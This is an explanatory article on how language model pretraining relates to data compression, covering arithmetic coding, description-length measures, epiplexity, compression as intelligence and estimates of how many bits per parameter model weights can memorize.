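# Compression in language model pretraining and how models adapt stored knowledge from a prompt

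## Prediction, code length and the argument from compression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers feed it a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that it gives more probability to whatever comes next. Information theory links this kind of prediction to data compression, because anyone who can predict a text well can also record it in fewer bits. Many researchers argue further that a model with a limited number of weights can predict that much text only by finding general rules, that it holds those rules in a compact and orderly form, and that this is why it can pick up a new task from a few lines of a prompt. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls the broad idea that effective compression can give rise to intelligence "a prevailing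 view".

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

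During training, each prediction's score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 scores 1 and a probability of 1/1024 scores 10, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The expected score is the cross-entropy loss, which developers usually report as an average per token. A variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss.

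The loss has a floor, because text is partly unpredictable. If D is the true distribution of texts and M is the model's, then

H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D‖M).

The left side is the cross-entropy. H(D) is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any model can reach, and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from wrong probabilities. For example, a source that emits one symbol 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per symbol. A model that gives both symbols even odds has a loss of 1 bit per symbol, so better prediction could save up to 0.53 bits.

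### From probabilities to bits

The same sum of logarithms also gives a text's code length, which is the number of bits needed to record the text losslessly using a model's predictions. Each token adds minus log2 of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, the text takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits. If eight tokens were equally likely at every step, each token would take 3 bits and the text would take 12.

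Arithmetic coding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into an actual string of bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe it as a gradual narrowing of the interval from 0 to 1. At each step the encoder cuts the current interval into slices, one per token in a fixed order, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the token that came. Take a vocabulary of eight words in alphabetical order, with "all" first and "well" last, and the text "all dogs bark well":

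| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| dogs | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| bark | 1/8 | 3 | 0.28125 to 0.296875 |
| well | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2890625 to 0.296875 |

"Dogs" starts halfway along its interval because, in this example, the words before it in the alphabet take up half the probability at that step. The last interval is 1/128 wide and contains every binary fraction that begins 0.0100101, so the seven digits after the point are the code. The decoder runs the same model, finds that the number lies in the slice for "all", feeds "all" to the model to get the next set of slices, and continues until it has recovered the whole text. The seven bits don't include the copy of the model that the decoder needs.

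Intervals do not usually line up so neatly with binary fractions, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the resulting waste at no more than 2 bits for an entire text, however long. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shortening the code, and Delétang and colleagues conclude that ordinary language model training already uses a maximum-compression objective. *Know Your Limits* (2025) ranks large language models as by far the most effective compressors of language in practice today.

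Mazor and colleagues proved that a good compressor is also a good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that texts earlier in dictionary order get earlier codes, as in arithmetic coding. People often claim this of any good compressor, but it fails for other compressors if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a text might give a huge number followed by its two prime factors. A compressor can store the factors alone and multiply them to recover the number, but a predictor that works from left to right has to factor the number to predict what comes next. The argument from compression only needs good predictors to give short codes, so this result doesn't undermine it, but it is a reason not to treat "prediction" and "compression" as synonyms.

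### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and much of the later evidence concerns particular parts of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of a residual stream. The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, which starts the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream serves as a kind of shared memory. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Below, "representation" means the vector of activations that a model computes for a token in its context at a given layer.

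The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them short vectors. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to mix the values. It then adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, using simple units, typically four for each dimension of the stream.

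Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values do not change as the text grows. The software can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the model fills this cache while processing the prompt, adds to it with each token it generates, and keeps it separate from the learned weights. When a prompt is mostly one long document, the cache in effect becomes the model's representation of that document, as *Cartridges* (2025) notes in explaining why long prompts take so much memory.

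Llama-3-70B has 70 billion weights, which occupy 140 gigabytes. For each token in the prompt, each of the model's 80 layers also stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads. Each key or value is a vector of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the total as 327,680 bytes per token, so a prompt of 128,000 tokens adds 42 gigabytes.

In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this figure with the size of the weights. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights take up about 0.07 bits per training token. Patel calculated that the cache takes up about 35 million times as much per prompt token. Karpathy, an AI researcher, replied that the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, whereas the cache is more like working memory. The contrast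 is useful, but the ratio compares storage space and probably overstates the difference in information. The cache is fully determined by the weights and the prompt tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of about 128,000. Most of the cache consists of results computed from those tokens and stored for attention to use.

### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the prompt, where the model's activations change but its weights do not. On its own, the prompt "pain:" would probably lead a model to predict English words about hurting. In the prompt "maison: house, chien: dog, pain:", the two pairs of French and English words make "bread" the likely continuation. If these examples raise the probability of "bread" from 1/1024 to 1/2, its code length falls from 10 bits to 1, so this kind of learning directly shortens the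 code.

Some researchers count any response to an instruction as in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) uses the term only for cases in which a pretrained model infers a statistical model from examples in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how the network does this in a single pass.

### Three senses of "compact"

A claim that pretraining makes a model "compact" could be about the data, the weights or the activations.

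The measure for the data is again code length, the number of additional bits needed to recover the text exactly, given the model.

For the weights, it is the model description length, the number of bits needed to specify the model itself. Delétang and colleagues charge 2 bytes for each weight, which is a reasonable count of storage. But a network has as many weights after training as before, so by that count training cannot make it any more compact. The interesting claim has to be that some shorter description exists which would reproduce the model's predictions. Elmoznino and colleagues express this through Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For a large enough dataset,

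K(data) = K(p) − log2 p(data),

where p is the process that generated the data. The first term on the right is the cost of describing that process and the second is the code length of the data under it. No general method can compute K exactly. The training loss, for its part, measures only the second term.

For the activations, compactness means that representations use few bits or few dimensions. *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression*, a 2026 conference paper, uses this sense when it argues that models come to keep only the information in their training data that matters for their objective. A representation with fewer dimensions can use more bits, since a single coordinate recorded very precisely can carry more information than a thousand coordinates that repeat one another.

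Different senses of compression can give very different results for the same model. For example, a model that has memorised a book gives it a code of almost no length, but any full description of the model has to contain the book. The model's activations may or may not be compact.

### The four premises

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2023 talk. *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a machine-made transcript. Suppose a very good compressor receives two files joined together. It will use patterns in the first to shorten its code for the second. The combined code will then be shorter than the two files' separate codes put together, and the difference measures the structure the files share. If the first file is a large amount of unlabelled text and the second is data for a task that someone cares about, compressing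 the text helps with the task. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs both files. Nobody can build one, but Sutskever suggested that training a large network approximates it, because a network is a small computer and SGD searches over the programs it can run.

As an account of how language models come to adapt to prompts, the argument needs four premises:

1. Lower loss is a shorter code for the text.
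2. A shorter code pushes the weights towards general rules.
3. Those rules appear as compact, structured representations.
4. Such representations let a model adapt quickly from a prompt.

Each of these premises can hold while the next one fails. Arithmetic coding establishes premise 1 but doesn't show how a model gets its low loss, which is the subject of premise 2. The case for premise 2 rests on compression pressure. When capacity is limited, a regularity that a model can reuse predicts more text than a stored instance does. For example, a procedure for addition covers all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers in far less space than a table of sums. But a memorised answer can lower the loss as much as a calculated one. A network with enough capacity could store its training text outright and reach a very low loss on it without containing any general rule. Elmoznino and colleagues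 point out that most training methods minimise error alone and encourage simplicity at best indirectly, through the design of the network or through regularisation (such as penalties on large weights). Premise 2 therefore depends on how much capacity the model has and which solutions SGD tends to find.

Even a model that has learned the right rules may represent them in a disorganised way. Sutskever conceded that his theory does not explain why representations should be linearly separable, meaning that a simple linear classifier can read categories off them, although in practice they very often are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows in small networks that correct output does not guarantee well-organised internals. The paper compares two networks that output a colour for each position in a picture and draw the same skull. One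 came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained with SGD to reproduce its image. Each unit's activity across the picture is an image, so the researchers could inspect every step of the construction. The evolved network built the skull largely from unified, separable parts, while the SGD network split single concepts into redundant pieces and mixed them with unrelated concepts. These are toy networks that each produce one image, and the extension to language models is a hypothesis.

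Two points give premise 4 some intuitive support but do not quite establish it. Kumar and colleagues observe that if a network does arithmetic in one place for calculus and in another for physics, a better method learned in the first will not carry over to the second. But this example is about further training, which changes the weights, and in-context learning does not change them. Elmoznino and colleagues add that simpler models generalise from less data, but they mean the temporary predictor that a network forms from its prompt, and a large, complicated set of weights might still form simple predictors. A researcher may also be able to read a tidy representation off the activations even though it plays no causal part in the model's answer.

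## Whether a shorter code for the data implies a simpler model

The code length for the data doesn't include the model's size, so a short code could come from good general rules or from an enormous model that contains much of the text. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to add the model's size to the code length, and the result depends heavily on how they measure that size.

### Compression with and without the weights

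In 2023 Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and encoded the pieces by arithmetic coding. Their largest model, Chinchilla 70B, had 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. According to their abstract, it reduced the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format made for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, made for audio, reached 30.3%. The figures in their detailed results are 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, still smaller than those for PNG and FLAC. Random bytes, which no method can shorten on average, grew to 100.8%.

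Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to pick up the patterns of each picture or recording from the earlier bytes of the same piece. Compression improved as a piece went on.

But the decoder also needs the weights. At 2 bytes each, Chinchilla's weights occupy 140 gigabytes, while the data is only one gigabyte. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original.

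| Compressor | Wikipedia, weights left out | Wikipedia, weights counted | Images, weights left out | Images, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, on the undivided file | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 211.3 | 62.2 | 262.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 14,048.0 |

When the weights are counted toward the compressed size, the small transformer is the best compressor of Wikipedia in the table. It is also the most specialized model there, since it was trained only on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file and more than doubles the size of the images when used to compress them.

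Later models give even shorter codes. Researchers usually report bits per byte, the code length in bits divided by the number of bytes in the original text, to compare models that use different tokens. Uncompressed text has 8 bits per byte, so Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia is 0.66 bits per byte. *Know Your Limits* reports 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile, a large public text collection from 2020. Both models may have been trained on some of those excerpts.

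In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested the Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after their release, which the models can't have stored. The models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights needed 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60 bits per byte, against 2.47 for the conventional compressor zstd. Most of this gain must therefore come from regularities that carry over to new text. But the sample was only one megabyte, so counting the weights at one byte each raises the total to 4,801 bits per byte for the smallest model and 112,001 for the largest.

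Which model compresses best depends partly on the amount of data, because a model's weights add a fixed amount to the compressed size, which matters less as the data grow. Greene estimates that the smallest model would overtake zstd once there were about 2.88 gigabytes of news to compress. By the same arithmetic, the largest would overtake zstd at about 60 gigabytes and the smallest model at about 530 gigabytes.

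### Two ways to count the model's bits

The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) of the shortest program that outputs a string x. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A string of a million zeros has a very small K. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than itself.

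Researchers have no general method for computing K. They can show that a trained network is simple by finding a short description of it, but they cannot prove that it has a large K. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a limit L such that no proof in the system can establish K(x) > L for any particular string x. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

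A two-part code is a practical substitute. It consists of a description of a model H followed by the data encoded with that model, and its total length is

L(H) − log2 P(x | H).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded using the model. Applying it requires choosing how to describe the model, and listing every weight is only one option.

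A prequential code avoids sending the model at all. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, built from the same random seed. The sender encodes the first item using the network's current predictions. The receiver decodes it, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, and they move on to the next item. The total length is

Σ −log2 p_{t−1}(x_t) + c,

where p_{t−1} is the network after training on the items before x_t, and c is the length of the training program. As Greene points out, the sum is the area under the training loss curve. The cost of the model appears as high losses early on, before the network has learned anything.

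The two codes can rank the same models differently. For example, the data might be the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, in random order. The decoder already has the pairs, so the code only has to supply the sums, which take 11 bits each when predicted at chance. The models to compare are a lookup table, a network with a million 16-bit weights that predicts at chance until it has trained on 10,000 pairs and then adds perfectly, and a 1,000-bit program for addition. The network's training program might take 5 kilobytes.

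| Model | Final loss on the data | Two-part code, bits | Prequential code, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
| Network that has learned addition | 0 | 16 million | 150,000 |
| Short program for addition | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two-part code is shorter with the table than with the network, even though the network has learned the rule. With the prequential code, the table's total is about 60 times the network's. The table needs 11 bits for every answer because no pair appears twice. The network's 16-million-bit description is wasteful, since anyone with the training program and the first 10,000 answers could rebuild the network.

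Finzi and colleagues also object to listing weights, which they say can greatly overstate the information in a large model trained on relatively little data. Delétang and colleagues mention that earlier work got better compression from prequential codes for networks with very many weights. They could not use one for Chinchilla, because both the encoder and the decoder would have had to retrain the model. Their 14,000% is therefore a fair measure of how much data must be transmitted to send Chinchilla to someone, but poor evidence of how complicated Chinchilla is.

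### Where simplicity could come from

All three models in the example have a final loss of zero. Cross-entropy measures only the data part of a two-part code, so two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss even if one uses a table and the other a rule.

In theory, a predictor can include the missing term. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal predictor that averages the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. For any program q, the ideal predictor's code for the data is at most ℓ(q) bits longer than q's code. Nobody can run such a predictor. In ordinary training, a preference for short programs has to come from something other than the loss, and there are several candidates.

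One is limited capacity. If a token averages 4 bytes, Llama-3-70B's 15 trillion training tokens make 60 terabytes of text. Compressed at 0.54 bits per byte, the rate of a larger model in the same family, that text would still take about 4 terabytes, while the weights take 0.14. So the model cannot have stored all of its training text, even in compressed form. But capacity only sets an upper limit on what a model stores. A model with room for a trillion bits does not lower its loss by using only half of them, and how much a weight can hold has to be found by experiment.

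Another candidate is that developers often train a model on most of its text only about once. The model then predicts each batch before training on it, so the training loss effectively measures how well it predicts new text. The lookup table would do badly here, with a loss of 11 bits on every new pair. If the same 810,000 pairs appeared ten times, though, it would have that loss only on the first pass, and its average loss would fall to 1.1 bits. Storing text lowers the loss where text recurs, and web pages contain many copies and quotations.

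In a single pass over the data, the training losses add up to the prequential code length, so in that sense the total includes the model's description length. Each step of gradient descent only lowers the loss on the current batch, so it doesn't minimise this total directly. Developers probably do more to minimise it, by keeping the network designs and settings that learn fastest.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, comes closer to an explicit penalty. It roughly adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. That sum can be read as a code length, because the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on zero is a square plus a constant, so small weights would have short codes. But the sum doesn't measure how simple the model's function is. For example, if a unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying its incoming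 weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the penalty but leaves every prediction the same.

Gradient descent is also biased towards certain solutions. For example, many pairs of weights satisfy w1 + w2 = 2, but gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, cite this kind of bias towards less complex solutions as one reason researchers use weight size as a proxy for simplicity. That proxy is debatable even in this example, because (2, 0) fits equally well and arguably has a shorter description. The bias is even harder to characterize in a transformer with billions of weights.

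If training does favour short rules, there is a mathematical reason to expect them to work on new examples. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random training examples, and a correct rule exists. Yang and colleagues give the standard bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where k is the rule's length in bits. A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples has an error rate below 0.7%, with 99% confidence. For a rule of 8.9 million bits the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing.

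The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. Yang and colleagues studied models that solve nested problems, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding one. Some models saw the full written working, while others solved each subproblem in a separate context. In the full working, the result of an inner step may happen to equal the final answer in every training example, and a model can learn to copy it. Copying is a shorter rule than the real procedure and fits the training data just as well. The models that saw the full working failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the models with separate contexts stayed accurate on much longer ones. A preference for simplicity can therefore favor a shortcut over the general rule expected under premise 2.

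### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run, but real networks have a limited amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues build that limit into the two-part code. Among all programs that finish within a time bound T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

which is the program's own length plus the expected code length of the data X. They call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The expected code length under P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much computation can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to it. An observer here can be any program or network.

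A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since the best model of it is the short statement that all strings are equally likely. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. An observer with unlimited computation could recover the seed, so the string contains no more information than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer the string is almost entirely random and has almost no structure.

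Finding P* exactly is out of the question, so they estimate it by training networks. The simpler method starts from the prequential code, which covers the data and the model together, and subtracts what the same data would cost under the finished network:

|P| ≈ Σ (log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_M(Z_i)).

Here Z_i is the training item at step i, P_i is the network at that step and P_M is the final network. The result is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The curve stays flat for random data and drops at once for very simple data, so the area is small in both cases. The area is large when the loss declines steadily over a long period. In the addition example the estimate would be 110,000 bits.

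This method is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. Requential coding is stricter. It trains a student network on text generated by successive versions of a teacher network, and the code records only what the student needs to reproduce that text. This takes about as many bits as the divergence between the two networks' predictions. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method, whose estimates are typically several times larger. The two methods mostly agree on which data have more structure, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

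Finzi and colleagues applied the measure to cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the loss fell quickly to its minimum, and under rule 30 it never improved. Under rule 54 it kept falling slowly as the models learned a large amount of structure. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating rule is a poor guide to how much a network will have to learn.

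An observer with limited computation may even need a longer program than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues' main example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Over many steps the grid fills with recognisable objects, such as static blocks, oscillators and "gliders" that move across it. An observer with enough computation can predict a distant future state by applying the rule repeatedly. An observer without enough does better to learn the kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide, and that catalogue takes far more bits than the rule. The researchers argue that the useful catalogue keeps growing with the size of the grid, but they have not proved it.

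Their experimental evidence comes from rule 54. One kind of transformer predicted the final row directly, while another wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct model had the shorter total code, and its epiplexity initially rose as its predictions improved. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the estimated description length dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned to apply the rule itself.

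A shorter code for the data went with a more complicated model at first and with a simpler one later. Finzi and colleagues expect the later drop in complexity to be uncommon. With natural data and realistic budgets, they think more computation will usually uncover more structure. If they are right, premise 2 is wrong as a claim that better compression makes the model simpler. A weaker version would still hold, that better compression usually means the weights contain more structure, some of it reusable. This fits the ordinary sense of "learning better" but gives no reason to expect the model to become small.

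Measured the same way and with equal computation, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Even in the text, structure was only a tiny part of the information. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks.

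### Whether compression amounts to intelligence

The best case for equating compression with intelligence starts from the ideal compressor. In his 2023 talk, Sutskever asked how a learner could be sure it had got everything useful out of unlabelled data. Solomonoff's bound suggests that it could be sure if it were the ideal compressor, whose code for the data would be longer than any other method's by at most the length of that method's program. With enough data, this difference would be small relative to the amount of data.

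The patterns that help with prediction can also be demanding. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's 2019 example of a murder mystery that eventually names the murderer. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the evidence who did it. The mystery's writer may have chosen the murderer first and never made that inference, so a predictor of human text may need skills that the writer did not use.

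Experiments have given the claim some support. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the models compressed text better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, with the loss measured in natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

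Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code the company held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

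The theoretical case is weaker than it looks, because the ideal compressor has unlimited time. AlphaZero, for example, learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, and by that measure the system learned almost nothing. Its skill came from a great deal of computation, which Kolmogorov complexity does not count.

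A model with a higher loss can also learn more that is useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. In one, the moves came first, followed by the final board position, which a model can derive from the moves. In the other, the board came first, and the model had to infer how the game had reached it. The board-first data were harder to predict, and so compressed less well, but had higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This comparison is between different arrangements of the data, so it doesn't show that a higher loss on the same data would ever be better.

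Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's measure. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress between them to post-training, the stages after pretraining, and to the shift to models that reason at length before answering. He also warns that changing the tokenizer or data can alter the scores.

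In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this gap in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and tested how well each one's base model, before post-training, predicted text newer than any of them, adjusting for their different tokenizers. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But at a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of code is probably not the main reason for the pattern Mowshowitz describes.

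## How much the weights can store

The case for premise 2 assumes that a model is too small to store its whole training text, so it depends on how many bits each weight can hold. Researchers usually give this capacity in bits per parameter, meaning bits per weight. A 16-bit weight takes up 16 bits of disk space, but measurements of how much information training stores in it range from under 1 bit to about 4.

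### Measuring capacity with random strings

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) divide what a model retains from training into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that generated the data, and unintended memorization is information about one specific dataset. Suppose a news article takes 3,000 bits to encode using the best possible general predictor of news, but only 1,000 using a model trained on that article. The 2,000-bit difference is unintended memorization, because no general knowledge of news could have supplied it.

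Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reuse the method and write the memorized bits of a text x as

m(x) = max(0, −log2 Q(x) − ℓ(x)),

where Q is the process that generated the text and ℓ(x) is its code length under the trained model. For natural text nobody knows Q. Any estimate needs a stand-in, and a stand-in that predicts poorly will make some generalization look like memorization.

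Random strings avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token with equal probability from a set of 2,048. Every string carries exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and nothing a model learns from one string helps it predict another. If a trained model encodes a string in 100 bits, its weights must hold 604 bits about that string. As a check, the researchers scored strings the models had never seen and found less than 0.25 memorized bits in each.

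Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on larger and larger sets of strings. The model stores nearly all of a small set, so the amount of information it stores grows with the dataset until it levels off. The highest amount is the capacity. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the parameters of a small model, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit training.

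Morris and colleagues also found that models memorized data until their capacity was full. With still more data, unintended memorization fell as the models began to generalize, which is the pattern that compression pressure would produce.

### Why the estimates differ

Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Each person's details carry about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained very small transformers to memorize random labels for short token sequences. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a set of random subject-relation-object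 facts.

| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts in biographies | About 2 |
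| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Facts in biographies | About 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Length of training explains part of the spread. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000, where an exposure is one occurrence of a fact in training, in any wording. Tan and colleagues' small model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still gaining slowly. Song and Ye's figure is probably low partly because they used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both tend to discourage memorization.

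The studies also count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall, while the random-string method also counts partial storage. Tan and colleagues' results for an adapter, a small set of new weights trained on top of a frozen model, show the effect of counting partial storage. Their adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the bits in 800 strings, which is about 1 bit per parameter. With 3,200 strings it stored only 54%, but that was 2.2 bits per parameter.

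The amount stored also depends on where the weights are. Among adapters with about 37,000 weights, those on MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those on attention layers stored 2.03. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71, because the network's output layer could not produce confident predictions. Adding one trainable number to rescale the output raised this to 3.23.

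Basareh and colleagues dispute that the number of facts a transformer can store grows in proportion to its size. In their one-layer models, the width needed to recall N facts grew only with the logarithm of N. For 49,920 facts, 4,617 weights outside the embedding table were enough. But these facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of those weights, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has a row for every entity and makes up 99% of the model. Counting all the weights gives the 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight in the table above, so the result is better evidence of where a model can store facts than of how many bits it can hold. For a large, well-trained model, 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a reasonable working range.

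### A worked example

A model with 7 billion weights can hold about 25 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight. If developers train it on 4 trillion tokens that average 4 bytes each, the training text is 16 terabytes. Compressed to 0.55 bits per byte, the rate that DeepSeek V3 reached on excerpts from the Pile, the text would take about 8.8 trillion bits, or about 350 times the model's capacity.

This calculation assumes that a capacity measured on random strings, in models of up to 1.5 billion weights, also applies to a larger model and to ordinary text. The compression rate comes from a much bigger model and a different collection of text. The figure of 8.8 trillion bits is the length of the shortest known code for the text, excluding the weights of the model that produces it. The text's real information content could be lower.

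Even large errors in these estimates would not close the gap, though. If nine-tenths of the text were exact copies of the rest, the gap would still be about 35 times. With a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, it grows to about 630 times. Even if every bit of every 16-bit weight stored text, the model would have room for only about one seventy-ninth of the code. The weights can therefore hold only a lossy record of the training text. Arithmetic coding with the same model is still lossless because the code supplies the information missing from the weights.

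A model that used its entire capacity to store this text word for word could keep about 46 gigabytes of it, or 0.3%. Facts need much less room than the sentences that state them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold that at 2 bits per parameter, if it saw each fact enough times in training. Their figure is a rough guess, but it suggests that a model can lose nearly all of a text and keep much of what the text was about.

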